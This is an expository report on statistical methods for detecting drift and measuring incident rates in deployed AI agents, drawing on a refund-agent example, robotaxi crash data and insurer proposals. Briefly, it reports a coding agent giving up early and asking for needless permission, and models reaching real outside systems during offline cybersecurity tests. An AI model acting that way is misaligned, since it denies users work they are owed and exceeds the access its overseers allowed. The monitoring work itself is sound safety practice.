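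Results vary even when nothing has changed, so the retailer first needs to measure how much they vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. An early example is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 study of ChatGPT, which found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaplan notes that the study also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, so a difference of that size between two versions would mean little.

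Kaplan also induced drift of known strength by training two small open models on medical advice that was partly harmful. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, but an average over all the traits tested would have hidden them because only some traits changed. When one model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The retailer should therefore replay tasks with the reasoning setting its live agent uses, and replay them again before changing that setting.

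Detecting a change in the rate of a rare mistake takes many replays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.75% at the 5% significance level, the retailer would need about 15,600 replays before the change and as many after it. If it chose harder tasks, on which the failure rate rose from 20% to 30%, about 300 on each side would be enough. These figures assume that each replay uses a different task, since replaying one conversation 300 times mostly measures how the agent handles that conversation.

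Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a public effort that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A retailer paying out $4 million a month in refunds could easily afford that.

A fixed set of tasks can only reveal faults that those tasks trigger. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the complaints about Claude Code. The bug that erased reasoning appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so replaying a session without pauses would miss it. A customer who took more than an hour to reply to the refund agent would trigger a similar bug. The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

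*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers run tests like these before adopting a model update, and block the update if the results fall below set standards. This works when the deployer chooses the version. If the provider changes the model but keeps its name, the retailer can only test after the change.

### Comparing tool use

Live traces contain unusual cases that a replay set lacks. A simple comparison counts how often the agent uses each tool before and after a given date, but measuring by tool calls instead of runs can hide a large change. Suppose the refund agent stops checking for earlier refunds in 10% of its runs. That check's share of all tool calls falls only from 12.5% to 11.4%, but the share of runs that include it falls from 100% to 90%, and on the first day 333 runs lack it. The order of calls also matters, because a check made after the payment cannot prevent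 a duplicate refund.

Stella Laurenzo, director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that, in the same audit, cases in which the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day.

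The timing fits the changes that Anthropic later admitted. However, Laurenzo linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning, and Anthropic replied that this setting affected only the display. The comparison was good evidence of a change but much weaker evidence of its cause. It also covered one company's work, which may have changed over those months.

### Control charts and CUSUM

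A control chart plots a quantity over time against limits based on its normal variation. If reversals are independent events with a steady average rate, their daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 16.7, the standard deviation is 4.1. A common limit is three standard deviations above the mean, so the retailer would raise an alert at 29 or more reversals in a day. If the reversal rate rose to 0.75%, or 25 a day, the chart would take about four days on average to trigger an alert. It is slower to detect small changes because it compares each day's count with the limit separately, so a rise to 20 a day would take about 29 days on average.

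A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence from successive days. To detect a rise from 16.7 to 25 a day, the retailer computes

new total = max(0, old total + today's reversals − 20.55)

and raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold. The number 20.55 is the count at which the two rates explain a day equally well:

(25 − 16.67) ÷ ln(25 ÷ 16.67) ≈ 20.55

On a normal day the total tends to fall by 3.9, and after the change it tends to rise by 4.45. Suppose the rate goes up on day 4:

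| Day | Reversals | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 + 15 − 20.55, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 0 + 22 − 20.55 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.45 + 18 − 20.55, raised to zero | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 + 24 − 20.55 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 27 | 3.45 + 27 − 20.55 | 9.90 |
| 6 | 23 | 9.90 + 23 − 20.55 | 12.35 |
| 7 | 26 | 12.35 + 26 − 20.55 | 17.80 |
| 8 | 25 | 17.80 + 25 − 20.55 | 22.25 |

With a threshold of 12, the alert comes on day 6, the third day of the higher rate, and with a threshold of 20 it comes on day 8, the fifth day. These delays are typical. No single day in the table would have crossed the simple chart's limit of 29.

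The new rate is 1.5 times the old one, so the average time between false alarms is at least 1.5¹² ≈ 130 days for the lower threshold and 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 days for the higher. The true averages are several times longer. The higher threshold allows about 17 more mistaken refunds before the alert, which is probably worth accepting for fewer pointless investigations. A CUSUM tuned to the smaller rise, from 16.7 to 20 a day, would detect it in about 15 days instead of 29.

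These guarantees depend on the Poisson assumption, which real reversals can easily break. If every mistake led to two reversals, a threshold of 12 would represent only six independent events, and the guaranteed minimum would drop from 130 days to about 11 (1.5⁶). Staff who skip weekends and catch up on Mondays also make the count more variable than the assumption allows. The retailer should adjust both rates for the number of refunds each day, which varies with the season. The normal rate of 0.5% is an estimate, and an error in it makes every later total slightly wrong.

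One large incident can also make the chart unusable. If staff reverse 300 duplicate payments in a day, the total jumps by 279 and stays above 12 for about ten weeks. The retailer should record the incident separately, take it out of the count and restart the total.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Many teams use an ordinary significance test instead. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each fresh set of data, so an analyst who runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). If the tests use overlapping data, the chance grows more slowly but still rises with each additional test.

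Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a test at the 5% level after each new observation on streams where nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

A better method treats evidence like the winnings from a series of fair bets. The retailer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets each day that the reversal rate has risen. In the refund example, it multiplies its money by

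1.5^(today's reversals − 20.55)

so a day with 24 reversals multiplies it by about 4 and a day with 17 by about 0.24. If the rate has not changed, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The retailer can look every hour for years and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process.

With this fixed bet, the retailer would lose nearly all of its imaginary dollar over 30 normal days, and the higher rate would then have to last about four weeks to win the money back. CUSUM avoids this problem because its total cannot fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. Li's method sets the size of each bet from past observations, so it can bet very little while nothing seems to be happening. It raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

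Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a method closely related to CUSUM, on a model update that made scores slightly more generous. In the first dataset, Page–Hinkley detected the change in 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the e-process. The shift was small and the e-process is Li's own method, so the result does not show that CUSUM would fail to detect a 50% rise in reversals.

### When the judge drifts

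Staff cannot read 100,000 traces a month, so the retailer may have a judge model score them, but the judge can change too. Suppose it normally marks 5% of runs as poor, and after an update it marks 7%. Either the agent got worse or the judge got stricter could explain the rise. The simplest check is to have the new judge score last month's traces again. If it also marks 7% of those as poor, the agent has probably not changed.

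An inaccurate judge can still be useful for detecting drift. Kaplan points out that if its biases stay the same, they cancel when one compares scores from before and after a change. The comparison will miss a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

Li made this check continuous. People first score a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and the judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes in the agent cannot affect these old examples, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed. One e-process monitors the anchors and another monitors the live scores. If both raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge when the anchor alarm comes first or follows the live alarm within a set number of items.

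The tests used existing datasets of model outputs that people had already rated, and made real changes to the judge. With 200 anchors, one of them scored after every five items, the method detected a switch to a more generous Gemini model in all 60 runs on the first dataset. With 50 anchors scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four runs. Li also told the judge to be stricter, which made the live scores fall as if the product had got worse. The method correctly attributed the fall to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 120 on a second dataset. Using too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than a delay. In another test, with an artificial shift, the method using the smaller set attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

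Netflix uses a similar check on live material. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that score short texts explaining why the service recommends a film. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, and their majority view counts as the correct answer. The judge passes if its agreement with that answer is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This allows for weeks when the texts are hard for people too, although a standard deviation from three raters is a rough estimate. No alert occurred in a five-week trial, so Netflix has not yet tested its response to an alert in live use. The weekly reviews also found confusing texts that passed every criterion, which the agreement scores would not have revealed.

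Fresh samples are especially important when the standard changes. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy, even if only the policy has changed. After the new refund law, the retailer's old judge would keep approving refusals on day 20, and its scores on the old anchors would still look perfect. If the retailer then corrected the judge, its disagreement with the anchors would trigger a false alarm, because their human labels also predate the law. Li acknowledges this weakness and recommends refreshing the anchors periodically. The retailer should relabel them on the day the law takes effect and update the expected answers in its replay tests at the same time.

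## Counting incidents against use over time

A refund agent can behave just as it did last year and still cause more incidents, because it may be doing more work. Suppose the retailer counts six serious incidents in one year and nine in the next. If the number of runs, called the exposure, doubled from 1.2 million to 2.4 million, the incident rate fell by a quarter, from one per 200,000 runs to one per 267,000. Someone who saw only the incident counts would think the agent had got worse.

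US rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, but not the miles their cars drive. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, examined 736 reported crashes and judged that people would probably have reported 22% of them to the police. Of those, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise and 10 involved Zoox (Jergler, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). Waymo had the most such crashes, but it also publishes its driverless mileage, and per mile those cars had 68% fewer of them than human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), nobody can calculate a meaningful rate for companies that don't disclose their miles. A company with a poor rate also has little reason to disclose its mileage.

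*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. This comparison needs no mileage data and covers every company that files reports, but it doesn't measure crash rates. Similarly, the retailer could learn from incident reports alone that half of its serious incidents are disclosures of customers' data, but not whether disclosures are common.

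### Choosing the unit of exposure

Insurers already use different units for different machines, such as days for robots and miles for robotaxis (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026). At least five units could be used for agents, and the choice can affect which of two deployments looks safer.

Suppose a furniture shop also has a refund agent. It handles only 200,000 runs a year, but its average refund is $600. Each run takes 30 tool calls and three minutes because the agent has to arrange for the furniture to be collected. The original retailer's runs take eight calls and 21 seconds, and its average refund is $40. Each run in both deployments includes two irreversible actions, the refund and the confirmation email. The retailer had six serious incidents last year and the furniture shop had three.

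| Unit | Retailer: yearly exposure and rate | Furniture shop: yearly exposure and rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1.2 million; one incident per 200,000 | 200,000; one per 67,000 | Retailer |
| Irreversible actions | 2.4 million; one per 400,000 | 400,000; one per 133,000 | Retailer |
| Tool calls | 9.6 million; one per 1.6 million | 6 million; one per 2 million | Furniture shop |
| Money refunded | $48 million; one per $8 million | $120 million; one per $40 million | Furniture shop |
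| Running time | 7,000 hours; one per 1,170 hours | 10,000 hours; one per 3,330 hours | Furniture shop |

The furniture shop's agent has three times as many incidents per run as the other agent, but one-fifth as many per dollar. Counts this small can also differ by chance. If both agents had the same underlying incident rate per run, the furniture shop would still have at least three of the nine incidents about 13% of the time.

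A good unit of use grows in proportion to expected losses. Tool calls are a poor unit for an agent that handles refunds, because most of them only look something up. An update that added more lookups would lower the incident rate per call even if the agent made just as many mistakes. Running time has a similar flaw, since a model that does the same work twice as fast, with the same mistakes, has twice the incident rate per hour. Hours make more sense for an agent that watches a system continuously and whose tasks have no clear beginning or end.

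Counting runs works for the retailer because its refunds are much alike. It works less well for coding agents, because one run might fix a typo and another rewrite a database. The amount of money moved is a natural unit for losses that grow with the size of a payment, but it doesn't reflect the harm done when the confirmation email for a $15 refund discloses somebody else's card details.

The best unit may therefore depend on the type of incident. Only a refund call can send $50,000 instead of $500, so the retailer can count overpayments per refund. It can count disclosures per email. If it later stopped sending confirmation emails for half of its refunds, it would expect half as many disclosures and no change in overpayments. A single rate per run would obscure that difference. The traces already contain all five quantities, so the retailer can store monthly totals for each and choose a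 unit when it has a specific question to answer.

### Building a record that lasts

Each deployment in the record needs an identifier that stays the same when the model, instructions or tools change, and a dated list of those changes. Otherwise, renaming the agent after a bad quarter could separate it from its earlier incidents. If the retailer launches a second agent in another country, with different refund law and customers, that is a new deployment and needs its own identifier.

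The retailer then adds a row for each period. The table below covers an invented year, and its last column shows what the retailer knew twelve months after each quarter ended.

| Quarter | Agent version | Runs | Refunds sent for approval | Near misses | Serious incidents known at the end of the quarter | Serious incidents known a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
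| 2 | 3.0, then 3.1 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 58 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 62 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 300,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 1 | 1 |

Near misses fell by almost two thirds in the fourth quarter because supervisors saw fewer refunds after the retailer raised the limit for refunds without approval from $200 to $500. Supervisors still found mistakes in about 1% of the refunds they saw, so the fall is not evidence that version 3.2 made fewer mistakes. Near-miss rates should therefore use their own measure of exposure, the number of actions that somebody checked.

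The figures first recorded for each quarter add up to three serious incidents, or one per 400,000 runs. The later figures give six, or one per 200,000. Insurers meet the same delay in ordinary claims and call the missing part "incurred but not reported". If past years show that half of all incidents are known when a quarter ends, the simplest correction is to double the early count. That works for the year as a whole but fails for the second quarter, because twice zero is still zero. A better correction adds the incidents that the retailer should expect but has not yet discovered:

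0 + 300,000 × (1 ÷ 200,000) × 0.5 = 0.75

This estimate depends on the assumed rate of one per 200,000, so the retailer should revise it as reports arrive.

Corrections can also lower a figure. The bank might recover most of a $50,000 payment, or staff might find that two tickets describe the same refund. The retailer should enter each correction as a new line with its date and reason and leave the old figure in place. Anyone who relied on the old figure can then find out when it changed.

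A change in the definition of an incident can distort a trend more than a late report can. According to IIHS, US robotaxi companies originally had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 the regulator raised the threshold to something closer to the one for police reports. A chart spanning that date would show fewer crashes even if the cars drove no better. The retailer can avoid this problem by recording the dollar loss from every event, however small. If it later lowers the threshold for a serious incident from $10,000 to $5,000, it can recount earlier years using the new threshold.

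Dated versions let the retailer calculate a separate rate for each version, but each rate is then based on fewer incidents. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each new release of Waymo's driving software as a change in the risk. If the paper's 648 crashes were spread evenly over every combination of four cities, three software versions and five quarters, each group would have about 11. The largest actual group has only a few dozen. With six serious incidents a year, the retailer could learn almost nothing about a single version.

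### When the record contains no incidents

Suppose the retailer's agent completes its first 300,000 runs, about three months of work, without a serious incident. The true incident rate is almost certainly above zero, even though dividing incidents by runs gives zero. A more useful estimate is the highest rate at which such a clean record would not be surprising.

If the chance of a serious incident is *p* on each run, and runs are independent, the chance of none in *n* runs is

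(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

Setting this equal to 5% gives *pn* = ln 20, which is very close to 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 ÷ 300,000 = 1 per 100,000 runs

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the real rate were higher than one incident per 100,000 runs, fewer than 5% of agents would get through 300,000 runs without an incident. The real rate may be well below that bound. At the rate assumed throughout for this agent, one per 200,000, a first quarter with no incidents would happen 22% of the time.

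The calculation assumes that the retailer would have noticed every incident. If monitoring catches only a share *d* of them, the clean record covers only the incidents it could have caught, and the bound becomes

3 ÷ (300,000 × *d*)

Anthropic's auto mode classifier caught 83% of real overeager actions in a small test. If the retailer's monitoring catches the same share of incidents, the bound rises to about 1.2 per 100,000 runs, or between 1.1 and 1.4 given the test's margin of error. If it catches half, the bound rises to 2. The retailer would have to measure what share its own monitoring catches.

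Late discovery has the same effect as a weak detector. In the table above, the retailer knew of only half of the year's incidents when each quarter ended, so on the last day of a quarter with no known incidents, its bound should be 2 per 100,000 runs, not 1. It can lower the bound a year later without any new runs if no old incident has turned up by then.

Monitoring that catches 83% of incidents on average can also miss one type entirely. If no filter recognises a disclosure written in ordinary words, then *d* is zero for those disclosures and a clean record puts no upper bound on how often they happen. The retailer should calculate the bound separately for each type of harm.

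A single serious incident in those 300,000 runs would raise the 95% upper bound only from 1 to 1.6 per 100,000. Even a full year with six incidents still leaves a wide 95% interval, from one incident per 545,000 runs to one per 92,000.

To show with 95% confidence that serious incidents happen less than once in a million runs, the retailer would need three million runs without one. That would take two and a half years at its present volume, and the retailer would probably replace the model several times before then. Runs are also not fully independent, because a faulty update can spoil thousands of them in an afternoon. This makes 300,000 runs under one version on ordinary days weaker evidence than the formula implies.

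### Waymo's claims per mile

Waymo's robotaxis are one of the very few AI systems for which researchers have known both the amount of use and the number of insurance claims. The most recent claims study that Jang cites, by Di Lillo and colleagues in 2024, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Other people made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, or 0.36 and 0.08 claims per million miles. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than those for newer human-driven cars with driver assistance.

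The percentages imply that average human drivers would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. The count of two injury claims is informative only because the distance and the human benchmark are known. Two observed claims are consistent with an expected count anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as 71%, which is still a large improvement, or as high as 99%.

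The rate also depends heavily on which events a study counts. The studies below cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Event | Number | Driverless miles | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the federal regulator, 2025–26 (Jang) | 648 | About 116 million | 5.6 |
| Crash that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS) | 64 | 50 million | 1.3 |
| Liability claim (Di Lillo and colleagues) | 11 | 25.3 million | 0.43 |

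An insurer that used the first rate to forecast claims would overestimate them by a factor of about thirteen. A retailer could lead its insurer to make the same mistake by giving it a count of every refund that staff reversed.

Insurers have so far resisted using crash rates in place of claims data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before its members rate automated miles differently from human ones. This is reasonable, because a robotaxi that crashes less often could still cost more per crash if its sensors are expensive to replace.

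Overall rates also hide differences between cities. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, although the sample was small. Jang's figures, which count more minor crashes, range from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall crash rate would rise even if the software drove exactly as before.

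Part of Austin's high figure may come from the way Jang estimated the miles. Waymo publishes mileage milestones, such as 200 million miles in February 2026. Jang interpolated between them and divided the total among the cities according to each one's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. A city where service began recently has a larger share of recent miles than of all miles, so this method gives it too few miles and too high a crash rate. Austin was the newest of the four cities. The retailer can avoid this problem by recording each deployment's exposure as it happens, rather than estimating it later from a company-wide total.

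IIHS wants better federal data for the same reason. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it welcomes the low crash rate "on a limited scale" but criticises the national system that monitors automated vehicles.

### What Anthropic's study of agent use measures

For AI agents in general, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, is the largest public study of exposure. The first of its two sources was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API by thousands of customers' agents. Anthropic used Claude to estimate, from each call and its instructions and conversation history, how risky the action was and how independently the agent was working, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude was also used to assess whether a person was involved, whether any safeguard was in place and whether the action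 could be undone.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

In Claude Code, the second source, automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% of sessions as users gained experience. Part of this rise may come from users changing a default setting that asked for approval each time. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

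The study did not record whether an action caused harm, so none of these numbers is an incident rate. The sample contains roughly 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. About one of them would have been harmful if one in 10,000 went wrong, and about 80 if one in 100 did. Anthropic's data fit either rate. Reversible actions can also do harm, as when an agent refuses a valid refund and the customer gives up.

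The number of interruptions is a poor proxy for the number of incidents. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. The retailer would therefore learn little about harm by counting how often its supervisors took over a conversation.

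The study is still useful as a description of exposure, within limits that Anthropic sets out at some length:

- It covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked these against internal data where they could.
- Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. The true share with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%.
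- The API data do not separate real work from tests. Many of the riskiest actions, such as apparent thefts of data, were probably security evaluations.
- Anthropic dropped groups of actions that too few customers performed, so rare uses do not appear.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. One coding job with 200 calls counts as much as 25 of the retailer's refund runs. This may be one reason irreversible actions appear so much rarer in the study than in the retailer's runs, where they make up two in every eight calls.

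Anthropic's later study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and Anthropic puts average use of the tool at 20 hours a week per user. Hours of use could be the denominator of an incident rate for a coding agent, but somebody would still have to count the incidents.

### The incident-to-usage index

An appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to track both incidents and use with public data. Trout and colleagues wanted a rate for advanced AI similar to deaths per vehicle mile. The available data could not give an absolute rate, so they asked whether incidents or use had grown faster between 2023 and 2025.

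The incident index averages four series. One counts entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI. Two come from company disclosures, such as accounts banned by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports of child abuse material. The last counts lawsuits, with 173 left after the researchers removed duplicates and unrelated cases. The usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages sent to ChatGPT, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight to offset the consumer measures. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, where data for that year exist.

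By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. On this measure, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years, to 19.6% of their starting level. The appendix also compares individual series, and those results vary much more.

| Incident measure | Growth | Usage measure | Growth | Final ratio, as a share of the starting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole incident index, 2023–25 | 3.8 times | Whole usage index | 19.3 times | 19.6% |
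| AI Incident Database, 2023–25 | About 2 times | Business spending on model access | 25 times | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–25 | About 3 times | Business spending on model access | 25 times | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports, 2024–25 | 5.1 times | Daily messages to ChatGPT | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

The last row is the only one in which both numbers come from the same provider, and it shows by far the smallest improvement. It covers one year instead of two, and OpenAI may have become better at finding violations. Even so, most of the large fall elsewhere in the table comes from dividing incidents from one kind of activity by a measure of another. For example, the database includes many incidents with consumer chatbots, which business spending doesn't cover.

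Trout and colleagues tested whether the result depended on any particular series. They recalculated the ratio after leaving out each series in turn, and it ended between 11.2% and 30.9%. They then left out every possible pair. Across both tests, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variations. It rose sharply in the one that left out both public incidents and lawsuits. They attribute this partly to missing data, since the remaining series, company disclosures, have very little data for 2023.

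These tests cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. Journalists may report a smaller share of AI failures as failures become ordinary, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this underreporting is the dominant bias in the database. If 10% of incidents reached the public record in 2023 and only 2% did in 2025, the measured rate would fall by 80% even if agents had not improved.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Company disclosures include prevented harms, such as banned accounts, and they increase when a company spends more on detection. The researchers also excluded a bulk removal of shared links that made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Including it would have raised the starting point and made later growth in incidents look smaller, so the exclusion worked against their conclusion. In the usage data, reasoning models inflate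 token counts, and Google's count includes AI in ordinary searches.

The index suggests that publicly visible incidents have grown more slowly than use. Trout and colleagues describe the result as directional and warn that three annual points cannot establish a trend statistically. The retailer could not use the index to estimate its own incident rate, because it shows only relative change and gives a banned account the same weight as a wrongful death suit. An insurer has to pay for total incidents, which nearly quadrupled on the same index.

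### Pooling records between companies

One retailer would need years to measure a rare failure, but several could do it sooner by combining their data. If ten similar deployments each completed 300,000 runs without a serious incident, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents would be one per million runs for the group, compared with one per 100,000 for a single deployment. The bound applies to the average across the ten, so one of them could still have a higher rate. It also assumes that the ten fail independently, which is doubtful if they all use the same model.

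Companies rarely pool such records. Rao and colleagues list the lack of incident sharing as one barrier to every kind of monitoring. Developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but know little about anyone else's. Public databases cover many companies but usually lack the details needed for pricing.

Trout and colleagues propose a shared insurer database in which each entry would contain a summary, the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the causes if known, and any forensic evidence such as tool call logs. Their preliminary list does not include exposure, or how much the AI was used. Without it, the database could show what incidents cost and what causes them, but not how often they occur relative to use. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how much policyholders use AI, which could supply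 the missing data.

Two successful precedents, in aviation and anaesthesia, also began with reports of things that went wrong. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from people in the industry and protects their privacy. Another aviation programme, STEADES, pools safety data across the industry. In anaesthesia, the Closed Claims Project gathered malpractice claims from insurers and used them to improve practice. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to cut deaths sharply while insurance became easier to get.

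These programmes are better precedents for finding causes than for measuring rates. A file of malpractice claims contains no operations that went well, and voluntary reports come only from people who choose to write in. An anaesthetist can still learn from fifty similar claims that a particular alarm would have saved patients. The retailer could learn from other shops' incidents that payment tools should state whether amounts are in dollars or cents, even if nobody knew how many refunds those shops had issued.

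Competition is the main obstacle to sharing claims data. In new markets, insurers have often kept this data to themselves, hoping to price more accurately than their rivals, and this hurt cyber insurance for some time. A US federal statute allows insurers to pool claims data, so antitrust law is not the barrier. Trout and colleagues argue that withholding data makes little sense for AI because the technology changes so fast that old data soon lose their value. That argument also weakens the case for a shared database, because its older entries would go out of date just as quickly.

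Companies are even less likely to volunteer near misses that could embarrass them. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure. Reviewers of the paper objected that, because agents work in so many industries, a form detailed enough to be useful might be too much work for companies to fill in. As a compromise, the paper proposes recording general types of agent failure and leaving the details of each industry to existing reporting systems.

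A shared database would also have to handle duplicates. The retailer, the firm that built its agent and the model provider might all report the same $50,000 refund. According to Axios, IIHS researchers had to discard roughly a quarter of the reported robotaxi crashes, partly because of duplicates. A common incident number, assigned by whoever reports first, would prevent most double counting.

An incident rate must be calculated from a pool that includes deployments with no incidents. Suppose insurers cover 50 refund agents that complete 60 million runs in a year, and ten of those agents account for 8 million of the runs and all 40 serious incidents. If the pool includes only those ten agents' records, the rate appears to be one incident per 200,000 runs. With records from all 50, it is one per 1.5 million.

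## What one deployment's record can show about its future risk

The pooled rate across 50 refund agents is one serious incident per 1.5 million runs. The retailer's agent had six in 1.2 million runs, 7.5 times that rate. The retailer's managers and insurer want to know whether next year will be as bad.

Deployment-specific risk evidence is data from one deployment used to estimate that deployment's future risk. Agents are also judged by several kinds of test, which Trout and colleagues define separately. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A performance evaluation measures how one system behaves under the conditions it is likely to face. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail.

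| Evidence | Example at the retailer | Main weakness as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model solves 92% of a public set of customer service tasks | The tasks, tools and instructions are not the retailer's |
| Performance evaluation before release | The agent handles 2,000 invented refund requests | Too small to reveal rare failures |
| Red teaming | Hired testers try to talk the agent into a $50,000 refund | Measures how badly the agent can fail, not how often |
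| Audit | An auditor confirms that refunds above $200 need approval | A control can exist and still fail |
| Industry average | One serious incident per 1.5 million runs | Hides differences between deployments |
| The deployment's record | Six serious incidents in 1.2 million runs | Few events, and the agent may have changed since |

Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for spotting trends but a poor basis for pricing a specific deployment. Two agents that use the same model can fail at very different rates because their instructions and safeguards differ.

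A replay of last month's conversations is a borderline case. The retailer learns about its own agent, but no money moves and customers can't respond to what the agent now writes. It makes sense to treat a replay as a test and keep its failures out of the incident count.

### From record to forecast

To use the record as a forecast, an assessor has to accept four premises:

1. The record contains the harmful events, or a known share of them.
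2. Nobody selected or edited the record to make the agent look safer.
3. The coming period will resemble the one that the record covers.
4. The frequent small events are informative about the rare large ones.

If all four premises are true and the retailer's volume stays the same, the best forecast for the next year is another six serious incidents, costing $300,000. After only one year with six incidents, chance alone makes the 95% prediction interval for the next year one to 16 incidents, or $50,000 to $800,000. Any doubt about the premises widens it further.

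### Harm missing from the record

A company can search its records for serious events and still miss one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search that year for cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run offline, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it.

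The retailer could make the same mistake by searching only the traces of its main refund agent and forgetting a copy that handles weekend traffic on another server. Better detectors would not help, because they would never receive the copy's traces.

The best remedy for missed incidents is a second search that works differently. Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

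With more events, two searches can give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose that the retailer's staff find 40 overpayments, its accountants independently find 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The accountants found 24 of the 40 that staff already knew about, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all overpayments, the total is

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

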